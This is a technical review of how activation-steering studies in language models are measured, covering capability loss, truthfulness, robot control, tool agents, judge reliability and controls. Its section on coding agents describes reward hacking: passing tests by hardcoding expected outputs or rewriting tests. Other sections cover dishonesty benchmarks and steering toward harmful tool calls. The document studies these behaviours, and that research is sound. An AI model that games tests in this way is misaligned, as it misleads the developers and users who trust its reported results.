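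Developers can separate the two kinds of loss by listing, before training, the tasks the model should fail and the tasks it must still solve. The second list should include tasks closely related to the forgotten material and prompts that mix forgotten and retained material. For a coding model trained to forget working exploits, it might include repairing the vulnerabilities those exploits target. Tasks on which reasonable people disagree, such as the Botox question, can go on a third list that counts toward neither score.

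The protected tasks also need to be rerun after every new unlearning request. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) finds that successive requests do more damage together than separately. Earlier unlearning has often already weakened the model's knowledge of the next batch of material, so unlearning that batch at full strength changes the model too much.

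Each run should be compared with the model before any unlearning. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares its method with a model that SimNPO had already changed. The HumanEval score fell from 45.1% to 41.5%, or from 74 solved problems to 68, and the paper counts ability as preserved because the difference is within the margin of error. The result is also consistent with a true loss of about 14 points, and the comparison leaves out any ability the model had already lost to SimNPO.

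## Factual answers and completed tasks under steering

Steering a model toward truthfulness is meant to make its answers correct, but it can also reduce false statements by making the model say less. A model that replies "I have no comment" to every question never says anything false, so a truthfulness score should be paired with a measure of how informative the answers are.

### True and informative answers

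*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), an early study of truthfulness steering, included such a measure. The researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. They trained a small classifier on the output of each attention head to separate true answers from false ones, then kept the heads whose classifiers did best. As the model wrote, they shifted the outputs of those heads toward the average for true answers. Later researchers compared this method, ITI, with CASS-RTL on hardware code.

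One judge model scored each answer for truth and another for informativeness. The main result is the product of the two scores. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so it adds nothing to the main result.

| Model | True: before | True: after | True × informative: before | True × informative: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 66.6% | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 88.6% | 51.5% | 74.0% |

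Alpaca's gain was almost entirely useful. Vicuna's truth score rose by 33 points, but its joint score rose by only 22.5 because it gave more empty answers. Dividing the joint score by the truth score gives Vicuna an informativeness of about 93% before steering and 84% after.

The joint score also changed which version of the method looked best. On LLaMA-7B, steering individual activation values scattered across many heads gave 55.3% true answers, compared with 45.1% for steering whole heads. But steering whole heads had the higher joint score, 42.3% compared with 39.2%.

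### Fewer errors or fewer answers

A joint score still doesn't show whether a model made fewer errors or just gave fewer answers. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, separates the two with a short formula:

errors per question = C × R

where C is the share of questions the model answers and R is the error rate among those answers. An intervention can reduce the product through either factor.

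Huang gives the example of DoLa, a decoding method that favors tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last one. On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised LLaMA-33B's share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. The share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, while the share of informative ones rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, so the model was giving informative answers to many questions where it previously hadn't. The share of informative answers that were false fell from 54% to 47%, but because there were more informative answers, false ones rose from 37% to 43% of all answers. Whether DoLa improved the results depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

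Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, applied several steering methods to the same benchmark. Their own method, IDEEA, clusters the activations for true and false answers separately, then pairs the clusters. During generation it uses the pair whose direction best fits the current activation, so the direction can vary with the input. CAA adds one vector at a single layer, and SEA filters the activations instead of adding a vector. The table, calculated from the reported averages, divides Llama-2-7B's answers into three groups.

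| Method | True and informative | False but informative | Uninformative | Errors among informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.7% | 6.3% | 37.0% | 10.0% |
| ITI | 50.9% | 4.0% | 45.1% | 7.3% |
| CAA | 75.7% | 7.3% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| SEA | 87.3% | 1.8% | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| IDEEA | 78.5% | 6.3% | 15.2% | 7.4% |

ITI and IDEEA had almost the same error rate among informative answers, but IDEEA gave a useful answer to 79% of the questions and ITI to only 51%. ITI's truth score rose from 93.7% to 95.7%, which looks like progress when taken alone.

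Wang and colleagues' breakdown shows refusals falling from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers under ITI, although they attribute ITI's result to a rising refusal rate. Uninformative answers that weren't refusals rose from about 0.5% to 14.5%. ITI did raise the joint score on four of the study's six models. SEA did best on Llama-2-7B. On Gemma-2-2B, SEA slightly lowered the joint score, from 27.9% to 27.1%, while IDEEA raised it to 57.2%.

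Error rates are hard to compare when methods answer different numbers of questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) illustrates this with one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident, so a fair test would compare both at the same answer rate. For steering, that could mean withholding the least confident answers of the model that answers more questions until the rates match.

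Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can teach a model to withhold answers that would mostly have been wrong. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), this training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 22.3% to 40.2% on one set of factual questions. Accuracy across all questions fell by less than 15% in relative terms, so most of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

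Some steering work also aims to make models withhold answers. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trained the effect of steering into a model's weights and cut hallucinations by about 30% to 40% on short factual questions. The model learns to answer questions it can get right and abstain from the rest, so the method mainly removes wrong answers rather than correcting them. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) steers Qwen3-4B toward or away from abstaining and counts both justified and unjustified abstentions. It does not score the remaining answers for correctness, so its results can't show whether a model that stopped abstaining answered correctly.

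### Correcting a wrong answer

Steering can correct an answer only if the model has the right one stored. *HACK* (2025) separates false answers the model gives despite having the relevant knowledge from those it gives because it lacks that knowledge. Steering reduced the first kind but not the second. It also made the model worse on questions it had previously answered correctly. Steering attention heads did the least harm, while steering the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, reduced factual accuracy enough to cancel the benefit.

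In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering corrected no false answers in any of 42 combinations of seven models and six steering strengths. The researchers trained classifiers to detect hallucinations from the activations of the models, which had 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and steered along the directions the classifiers had found. They steered only one token position at one layer, so a broader intervention might have done better. The directions may also accompany false answers without causing them.

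Dishonesty is a different problem, because a dishonest model has the right answer and conceals it. Herbster and colleagues built test conversations in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. A written record lists what the model must disclose, and omitting any of it counts as dishonest. A model therefore can't do well by staying silent, much as it can't do well on the true-and-informative score by giving empty answers.

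The same honesty direction also raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, from 53.6% to 81.2% with target projection and 75.5% with mirror projection. Target projection also caused the large MMLU loss on this model. MASK measures honesty separately from accuracy, so the gain means fewer lies but not necessarily more correct answers.

Herbster and colleagues also tested steering in *Among Us*, a game in which two impostors try to deceive the other players, the crewmates. Steering only the impostors toward honesty cut their win rate from 51% to 5% with target projection and to 20% with mirror projection. The researchers wanted this drop, because the impostors' task is to deceive. But the impostors could also have lost because steering made them play badly. Steering the crewmates in the same way would help show whether honesty or bad play caused the losses, since crewmates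 should be able to win honestly.

### Following a passage that contradicts the model's memory

Many applications need a model to answer from a passage it is given, even when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. Such a contradiction is called a knowledge conflict. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered the answers in passages and collected questions that models still answered from memory. Steering succeeded if the model then gave the passage's answer.

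That answer is usually false in the real world, so the test measures faithfulness to a source rather than truth. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. A model that copies the name is faithful to the passage but wrong if the question is who holds the office today.

Zhang and colleagues compared two methods that steer with features from sparse autoencoders. SPARE uses a large batch of features that correlate with following the passage. Their own method, KPI, boosts features one at a time to see which others they activate, then keeps around ten that many others activate. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B on two datasets, NQ-Swap and Macnoise. The right-hand columns cover questions without a conflict, almost all of which the model answered correctly before steering.

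| Method | Ignored passage now followed: NQ-Swap | Macnoise | No conflict, still correct: NQ-Swap | Macnoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.7% | 2.5% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| SPARE | 69.5% | 43.0% | 76.8% | 95.3% |
| KPI | 79.3% | 75.8% | 99.2% | 95.5% |

The left-hand columns are roughly repair rates, and 100% minus the figure in a right-hand column is roughly a breakage rate. On NQ-Swap, SPARE broke about 23% of the answers that needed no correction, while KPI broke less than 1%.

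A third dataset shows the net effect of steering, because the researchers chose its questions regardless of whether the model had failed them. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B followed the passage on 48.0% of these questions. SPARE cut this to 13.1% with the settings from NQ-Swap and 11.1% with those from Macnoise, while KPI raised it to about 60% with either. SPARE succeeded on about half of the questions the model had originally failed, so a test limited to those questions would have made it look like a clear improvement for this model.

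In these tests the researchers steered only the last token of the prompt. When they steered every token instead, SPARE's MMLU accuracy fell from 64–70% to 23–30%, about the level of guessing, and the models wrote fragments of web addresses instead of answers. KPI still scored 60–67%. The researchers had chosen both methods' settings for a single token, so a weaker version of SPARE might have avoided this drop. Even so, the result suggests that a setting that is safe at one position may not be safe throughout a long answer.

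Steering one token could also do damage that did not show in MMLU scores. With the Macnoise settings, SPARE left Gemma's MMLU score within a point of the original but cut its accuracy on grade-school math problems from 62.6% to 53.0%. KPI cut math accuracy only to 61.0%.

### Robots that move higher or faster

In robotics, a failed task is easy to recognize. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug in the microwave" and produces the movements of a robot arm. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Babu, Kotevska and colleagues steered one such model, OpenVLA, to move its arm higher or faster in simulation. They compared ways of setting the activations of ten neurons associated with motion.

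The simplest steering method sets all ten neurons to a constant value. At a value of 20, average task success fell from 71.37% to 27.37% for height steering and to 1.8% for speed steering. In the microwave task, the steered arm lifted the mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave.

Babu and colleagues replaced the constant with a feedback controller, which adjusts the strength as the robot moves. At each step t, it measures the error eₜ, the gap between the target height or speed and the actual one, and sets

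αₜ = K_P eₜ + K_I (e₀ + … + eₜ) + K_D (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The three terms form a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. The first term responds to the current gap, the second to a gap that persists, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. The three K values are fixed weights, and the researchers limited α to between 0 and 20. They also trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for both reaching the steering target and succeeding at the task.

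Both controllers restored success to between 71% and 76%. The table averages the paper's results over its four sets of tasks.

| Method | Success, steering height | Average height | Success, steering speed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | 1.8% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
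| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

The controllers hardly changed the robot's height or speed, so leaving them off would have worked about as well on these tasks. Babu and colleagues argue that averages can hide the effect, because an arm has to go low and slow down to grasp things. But their alternative measures, which count only movement above a certain height or speed, also stayed close to the unsteered values under both controllers, though they rose under fixed steering.

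Another possible explanation for the learned controller's higher success rate is that it learned to improve the robot's performance in ways unrelated to height or speed. The researchers trained a separate version for each task and rewarded it for completing that task.

Results on a second benchmark, BridgeData V2, are more convincing. The height measure rose from 39.2 without steering to 47.3 with the PID controller, 48.1 with the learned controller and 48.0 with fixed steering. Success rose from 40% to 46% with the PID controller and 47.6% with the learned one, but fell to 12.5% with fixed steering. For speed, the learned controller raised the average from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40% to 48.9%. Fixed steering reached 25.2 cm/s, but only 14.9% of its attempts succeeded. Feedback can therefore steer behavior without reducing success, at least on these pick-and-place tasks.

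### Agents that use tools

Studies of steered software agents don't always check whether the agents complete their tasks. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B toward traits such as autonomy and eagerness to use tools. The model worked through 50 scenarios of up to five turns each. It could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help, and the tools returned prepared replies.

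Without steering, the model made no tool call in 38% of the scenarios. Steering toward tool use at α = 2 raised this share to 58%, the opposite of the intended effect. But the average number of calls per scenario, excluding questions to the user, rose from 0.30 to 1.48. The model used tools in fewer scenarios but made more calls in each, about 4.3 on average compared with 2.2 before. At α = 3, the share with no tool call fell to 26%, and 88% of all calls were web searches.

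| Tool-use steering, all tokens | No tool call | Questions to the user per scenario | Other tool calls per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| α = 1 | 52% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| α = 2 | 58% | 0.34 | 1.48 |
| α = 3 | 26% | 0.26 | 4.00 |

None of these figures measures whether the agent finished its task. More searches might mean more thorough research or the same query repeated, and an agent might sometimes need no tools.

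A more serious weakness of Yap's autonomy measure is that an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score, because the measure counts an agent as autonomous if it never asks the user for help. Steering toward autonomy at α = 2 did produce more independent action, with other tool calls rising from 0.30 to 2.10 per scenario. At α = 5, the model stopped calling tools altogether, which Yap treats as a collapse.

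### Steering coding agents away from cheating

In one form of reward hacking, a coding agent passes its tests without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program or rewriting the tests. A UC San Diego thesis, *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, looked for a "cheating direction" in a coding model's activations and subtracted it while the model worked. The thesis used ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the written specification, so any program that passes them violates it.

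The thesis reports legitimate solutions alongside cheating. The counts below are the whole numbers that best fit its percentages for 103 tasks.

| Steering | Cheating | Legitimate solutions | Legitimate solutions per cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% (8 tasks) | 23.3% (24 tasks) | 3 |
| While reading the prompt only | 3.8% (4 tasks) | 12.6% (13 tasks) | about 3 |
| Throughout | 1.0% (1 task) | 13.5% (14 tasks) | 14 |

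Steering only while the model read the prompt halved the cheating, but it also nearly halved the legitimate solutions. The ratio of cheats to legitimate solutions hardly changed, so on these tasks it mostly made the model succeed less often, whether by cheating or legitimately. Steering throughout was more selective, preventing seven cheats with a net loss of ten legitimate solutions.

The pattern was different on the tasks where the model was most inclined to cheat. With steering during the prompt, the model never cheated and legitimately solved 31.3% of these tasks. With steering throughout, it cheated on 6.3% and solved 50%. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 16 tasks, in which 6.3% would be one task, so they can't establish which version is better.

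A developer who reviews every program might still prefer the unsteered model's 24 good solutions and 8 cheats to the steered model's 14 good solutions and 1 cheat. Someone who deploys code without reading it might prefer the steered model.

All these tests are much shorter or easier than the work the strongest models can now do, which includes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A TruthfulQA answer is usually a sentence or two, and Yap's agents stopped after at most five turns. The robot's tasks could run for 900 control steps, but they only involved moving a few objects in a simulation. The coding model in the thesis solved fewer than a quarter of its tasks even without steering. Over a day-long task, small errors caused by steering could accumulate across hundreds of actions, but a capable agent would also have more chances to notice and repair them, and short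 tests can't show which effect would be larger.

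## How far the tests, judges and controls can be trusted

A joint success rate is only as accurate as the tests, scanners and judges that decide which outputs count. Researchers can check these instruments against human judgments or other instruments. Even when the measurements are accurate, a steered model may show the target behavior for a reason unrelated to the concept the vector is named after. To find out why a vector works, researchers need controls, such as steering in random directions.

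### Tests that miss bugs or reject correct programs

A program can pass a few tests and still contain a bug. Suppose a bug affects one input in ten and the test inputs are random. Three tests, the number in MBPP, would all miss it 73% of the time (0.9³). Eight tests, about the average in HumanEval, would all miss it 43% of the time, and bringing the chance below 5% would take 29 tests. Test writers can do better by choosing inputs that often cause trouble, such as empty lists.

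Tests can also be too strict. If steering makes a model use NumPy, its program may return an array where the test expects an ordinary list. The program then fails the test, and the study counts it as broken even though the numbers are right.

The tests for DuoSteer, which steers with separate safety and correctness directions, could have both problems. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* notes that each task has only a few fixed cases and that outputs must match exactly. On the 51 code injection tasks, the unsteered model passed the tests on 22, but GPT-4.1 judged only 13 of its programs correct, so at least nine programs passed the tests but were judged incorrect. DuoSteer raised the number that passed the tests by four, but the number judged correct by only one.

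Generated tests can enforce arbitrary choices that the task never specified. For SecCodePLT+, Dai and colleagues had a model write test inputs and used the outputs of each task's reference solution as the expected answers. If the reference rounds to two decimals and the task never mentions rounding, a correct program that doesn't round will fail. This might partly explain why GPT-4o solved so few of those tasks, although Dai and colleagues attribute the low scores to the tasks' difficulty.

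Well-known benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified gives models real issues to fix in Python projects and runs each project's tests on the result. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

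Prior exposure to the test problems can also affect steering results. If a model has memorized a solution, steering may disrupt its recall without making it worse at programming. The breakage rate would then overstate the damage on new problems.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, October 2026) uses a more demanding standard, grading a change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. A change could pass every test and still fall short, for example by duplicating code the project already has. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

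### Scanners and judges make opposite mistakes

Dai and colleagues checked their security scores by inspecting a sample of programs that Mistral had written with SVEN. The paper's text gives the sample size as 44, but the results cover 42 programs, 21 of them vulnerable. The table compares three static analyzers and two LLM judges.

| Evaluator | Vulnerable programs found | Vulnerable programs missed | Safe programs flagged | Correct verdicts, out of 42 |
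|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 19 | 0 | 23 |
| Bearer | 9 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Bandit | 3 | 18 | 2 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 1 | 18 | 23 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 | 0 | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL and Qwen were equally accurate, but CodeQL missed almost every vulnerability, while Qwen flagged almost every program as vulnerable. Llama flagged every program, so its verdicts could not separate vulnerable programs from safe ones. Qwen flagged one program for leaking sensitive data through its logs, but the program had no logging.

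Combining the three analyzers helps only partly, because together they found at most 14 of the 21 vulnerabilities, even if no two found the same one. A study that calls a program secure when none of the three raises an alert would therefore have counted at least a third of these vulnerable programs as secure.

Whether a method appears to work can also depend on the scanner. On SecCodePLT+, PromSec made DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral less secure when measured with Bearer, but more secure when measured with Bandit.

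### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often validate a judge by comparing its labels with a person's. Simple agreement can mislead, because two people who each call 95% of programs secure will agree on about 90% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

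Lunghi and colleagues had two software engineering experts label the same 50 RiskyPy programs as secure or not. Their counts imply the following table.

| | Second expert: secure | Second expert: not secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: secure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| First expert: not secure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The experts agreed on 15 + 18 = 33 programs, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.66. By chance, both would say "secure" 0.60 × 0.34 of the time and "not secure" 0.40 × 0.66 of the time, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.468. This gives κ = 0.192 / 0.532 = 0.361, which is only "fair" agreement on a common scale.

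The study's LLM judge agreed with the first expert on 37 programs and with the second on 36, with κ around 0.46 for both. The experts agreed with each other less, but that doesn't mean the judge is more accurate. The published κ values imply that the judge rated about 29 programs secure, so it was nearly as lenient as the first expert.

One expert rated 60% of the programs secure and the other 34%, so an absolute security rate on this benchmark depends heavily on whose standard the judge follows. Comparisons between methods are more reliable because the same judge scores each method, but they can still mislead if one method produces more of the borderline programs on which the experts disagreed.

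Correctness seems easier to judge. GPT-4.1, the correctness judge for DuoSteer, agreed with one of the paper's authors on 467 of 500 programs, with κ of about 0.87. Yan and Yao told the judge to ignore security flaws, so that insecure programs wouldn't count as incorrect for that reason alone. But a disagreement rate of 6.6% amounts to three or four programs out of 51, more than the one-program gain measured on code injection. Because only one person labeled the programs, the comparison also can't show how often two people would have disagreed.

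### Scoring with the tool that guided the change

If a model revises its code until an analyzer raises no alerts, that analyzer will show an improvement. Lunghi and colleagues measured how misleading this can be. They tested four analyzer-guided strategies on three models, using RiskyPy. For each of the 12 combinations, they compared the change in working programs without alerts with the change in working programs that the LLM judge rated secure.

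| Change in percentage points | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B: no alerts | Judged secure | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash: no alerts | Judged secure | Qwen2.5-72B: no alerts | Judged secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 | −4.1 | +43.8 | +13.7 | +27.9 | −4.1 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 | −4.1 | +48.4 | +9.1 | +29.7 | −4.6 |
| Comment | +24.7 | 0.0 | +12.3 | −6.8 | +28.8 | +0.5 |
| Steering (through the prompt) | +21.9 | −2.7 | +47.0 | +11.9 | +25.1 | −4.1 |

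The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 cases. The judge's labels confirmed a significant gain in only two, Steering and FDSP with Bandit, both on DeepSeek. The share of programs that worked and were judged secure fell in seven of the 12.

One reason is that many alerts were false. The analyzers flagged 76% to 90% of the working programs that the models wrote without guidance, but the judge considered 39% to 52% of the flagged programs secure. Removing a false alert improves the program's analyzer score without making the program safer. In other cases, the model removed the flagged pattern but left the program vulnerable.

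The judge's errors can't easily explain the gap. If the judge mislabeled a quarter of all programs at random, a true security gain of 28 points would shrink to about 14 but wouldn't usually turn into a loss.

A second analyzer isn't necessarily an independent check. Bandit and Semgrep share rules for the most common patterns in these benchmarks, such as `eval` and unsafe XML parsing, so code that passes one often passes the other. Tests that attack the program are more independent, but they require a program that still works well enough to attack.

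Evaluations of activation steering can be circular in the same way. CodeQL labeled the examples that Yan and Yao used to build DuoSteer's safety direction, and it also scored the steered programs. The direction could therefore partly represent code whose flaws CodeQL can't detect. Yan and Yao reduced this risk by choosing weaknesses with validated CodeQL queries, and they advise reading the result as a rate of detectable vulnerabilities. An attack test or a manual review would show how many undetected vulnerabilities remain.

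### What a steering control can rule out

Controls test whether a vector changes behavior through the concept in its name. Each one addresses a different alternative explanation.

| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Any disturbance of this size would have the same effect | Steer in random directions |
| Any vector built from these examples would have the same effect | Shuffle the labels and build the vector again |
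| The vector makes the model disagree with the user | Test the same facts with a user who is right |
| The vector makes one answer more likely, whatever the question | Steer on questions the model already answers correctly |
| The vector acts through something that similar targets share | Compare it with a vector for a competing target |

### SteerCheck: random and shuffled directions

*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examined the first three controls. Its main experiment used the usual difference in averages as the vector to steer Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

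They first adjusted the strength of the real vector and each control until all of them changed the model's token probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount, measured by KL divergence. Giving the vectors the same length wouldn't ensure that they disturbed the model equally. They never used the sycophancy questions to set the strengths.

They then tried 320 random directions. The real vector raised the model's preference for the right answer by 4.23 on a logit scale, more than any random direction. But the random directions still raised it by 1.12 on average, about a quarter as much. Researchers who compared their vector only with the unsteered model would have attributed that part of the effect to the concept too.

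A random direction is a weak control because it is almost certain to be nearly unrelated to the real vector. Shuffled labels are meant to be a stronger control. Each pair of examples gives a difference between a desired and an undesired response. Luo and colleagues reversed a random selection of these differences and recomputed the average, which should remove the concept but leave the rest of the construction unchanged.

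Shuffling can leave much of the original direction in place. Suppose three pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), which average to (3, 0). Reversing the second difference turns it into (−3, 1), and the sum becomes (3, 2), which still has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the original direction. When the differences mostly lie along one line, their sum tends to stay near that line whichever signs are reversed.

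Luo and colleagues summarize the problem with a number that takes no extra model runs to compute:

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the real vector rescaled to length 1 and rms is the root mean square. A approximates the standard deviation of the cosine between shuffled and real vectors, so a value near 1 means that shuffling removes very little. In this experiment A was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random directions. Adding more pairs doesn't necessarily lower it.

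About a quarter of the 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, slightly too many for the study's preset threshold, so the real vector formally failed the comparison. But all four were very similar to it, with cosines above 0.8. This doesn't invalidate the statistical test, but it means researchers should report how similar their shuffled vectors are to the real one.

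SteerCheck's second criterion requires the benefit to extend beyond the average, so it uses the seventh-lowest result among the 128 questions. That result was −1.5, which means steering made some answers considerably worse. The real vector failed this criterion against every type of control. Vectors that steer toward French met the full set of criteria on two models, so it is possible to pass.

The researchers tested whether steering corrected facts or merely made the models contradict people. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with two scoring methods each. Steering raised the score for correct answers in all four cases when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of the four when the user was right, as one would expect if the vector encouraged disagreement in general.

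The one exception was a Qwen result, but Qwen did worse when three people rated the models' written answers. When the user was wrong, steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17.2 points more often, compared with 1.6 points for Qwen. DeepSeek's written answers didn't get worse when the user was right. An LLM judge had an F1 score of 0.56, below the 0.80 that Luo and colleagues had required in advance, so it was too inaccurate to settle the question. The written answers are also limited evidence, because a 64-token cap cut off nearly all of them.

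### The semantic-specificity test

A vector can pass a random-direction control even if it only makes the model favor one answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows this with logic questions whose answer is either "entailment" or "contradiction". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct almost always answered "entailment". It correctly accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice.

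The researchers built a vector from the difference between successful and failed answers to contradiction questions. When they applied it only to such questions, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. Random vectors of the same length changed nothing, so the vector looked specific by that control.

Their test, which they call Cross-Rule Transfer, has four steps:

1. Find related types of question that the model already answers correctly at least 95% of the time.
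2. Steer on all of those questions, without using any knowledge of which ones need it.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy and count how many new errors give the answer the vector was meant to encourage.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, classify the vector as a repair of the model's reasoning. If accuracy falls and the errors are mostly that one answer, classify the vector as a label override.

Steering reduced accuracy on 500 entailment questions from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model wrongly answered "contradiction" twice before steering and 298 times afterward. Steering only the token that states the answer reproduced the original 100% success rate, while steering only the written reasoning before it never succeeded. Raising the logit of "contradiction" worked as well as the steering vector.

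A shuffled-label vector also scored 100% on the contradiction questions. As in SteerCheck, shuffling had not removed what it was supposed to remove. Yuan and Vlachos explain that the success and failure labels were almost perfectly tied to the two answers, so even the shuffled vector pointed from one answer to the other.

The collapse to 40.4% occurred at a strength of 1.5, and the paper is inconsistent about weaker strengths. According to its text, no strength restored the contradiction answers without damaging the others. But its table of strengths lists 100% accuracy from 0.25 to 1.0, and according to an appendix, those scores cover contradiction questions. A weaker strength might therefore have done less harm.

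Yuan and Vlachos recommend five checks for any steering result:

1. Run the test above and confirm that accuracy on already solved tasks doesn't collapse.
2. Report side effects both with steering always on and with steering limited to the target tasks.
3. Compare how often the model gives each answer before and after steering.
4. Compare the vector with a direct increase in the target answer's logit.
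5. If the weights are available, measure how closely the vector matches the direction that separates the answers in the model's output layer.

They leave the fifth check to future work. The fourth check would suit the experiments that steered coding models toward a library, because a hit there may reflect only a preference for the library's name.

The test is better at exposing a label override than at proving that reasoning has improved, so "repair" overstates what a pass shows. A vector too weak to change anything would also preserve accuracy on solved questions, so a vector must also succeed on the target questions at the same strength.

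### The competing-target test

The last control applies to similar targets. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. The Kantian vector might raise the Kantian score only by making the model reason about ethics more explicitly. If so, the utilitarian vector should raise that score too.

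An LLM judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for both frameworks. For a target t with competitor t̄, the specificity of the vector is

Spec(t) = Y_t(v_t) − Y_t(v_t̄)

where Y_t is the score for the target, and v_t and v_t̄ are the two vectors. Suppose the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score from 0.2 to 0.5. That looks like a large success, but if the utilitarian vector also raises it to 0.5, the specificity is zero. Xu and Sun average the specificity over the two targets and test whether it falls below 1/12, half a point on the judge's six-point rubric.

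They also set a usefulness rule before looking at the held-out results. On average, a vector had to:

- raise both the target score and the score for applying the framework to the situation by at least 1/12
- raise them by at least 1/24 more than random vectors did
- lower factual accuracy and coherence by no more than 0.05 each, with losses in at most a tenth of the answers
- raise refusals by no more than two percentage points

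During development, three of the steering setups passed this rule even though their specificity was near zero. A vector can therefore be effective, beat random directions and preserve quality without producing the framework it is named after.

No vector passed either test on eight new moral dilemmas in any of the three models. At the stronger setting, between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical word for word, depending on the model. Asking for a framework did separate the two frameworks, raising one score and lowering the other. Most of each vector represented a general request to apply some ethical framework, and only 5% to 8% of its squared length distinguished one framework from the other.

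The strengths in this experiment were fairly low, from a sixth to a half of the natural difference between prompts with and without the framework, so Xu and Sun also tried the full difference and twice that. Pairs of vectors reached the 1/12 margin in only one model, where both vectors pushed the scores in the same direction, one more strongly than the other. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone passed at twice the natural difference, so the test doesn't reject every vector.

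An LLM judge gave the scores, and there are no human ratings to compare them with. A second judge reached the same overall classifications but agreed only weakly with the first on the Kantian scores. The result for the identical answers doesn't depend on either judge, because any consistent scorer would give them the same score.

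## What evidence a steering claim should carry

How much evidence a steering study needs depends on what it claims. The standard below is this reference's own proposal, though most of its parts come from published work. Each claim also needs the evidence listed for the claims above it.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Causal: the direction influences the behavior | A change in the target hit rate; controls for other explanations |
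| Useful control: a developer could rely on the vector | Same-output tests; a before-and-after table of tasks; a comparison with prompting at equal target hit rate |
| Alignment progress: the vector makes the model safer or more honest in use | Realistic tasks; shifted prompts, which differ from those used to build and tune the vector; a steering strength fixed on held-out data |

### Causal claims

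A causal claim needs random directions, shuffled labels and a competing target as controls. If the target is one particular answer, it also needs Yuan and Vlachos's checklist. Using only random directions as a control can mislead. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) steered models toward and away from harmful tool calls. In Llama-3.1-70B, one vector raised the rate of harmful calls by 27.5 percentage points. Random directions never changed the rate by more than 1.63 points in any of the study's larger models, but a vector built from shuffled labels raised it by 46.5 points. A random disturbance is therefore not enough to produce the effect, but these results aren't good evidence that the correct labels matter.

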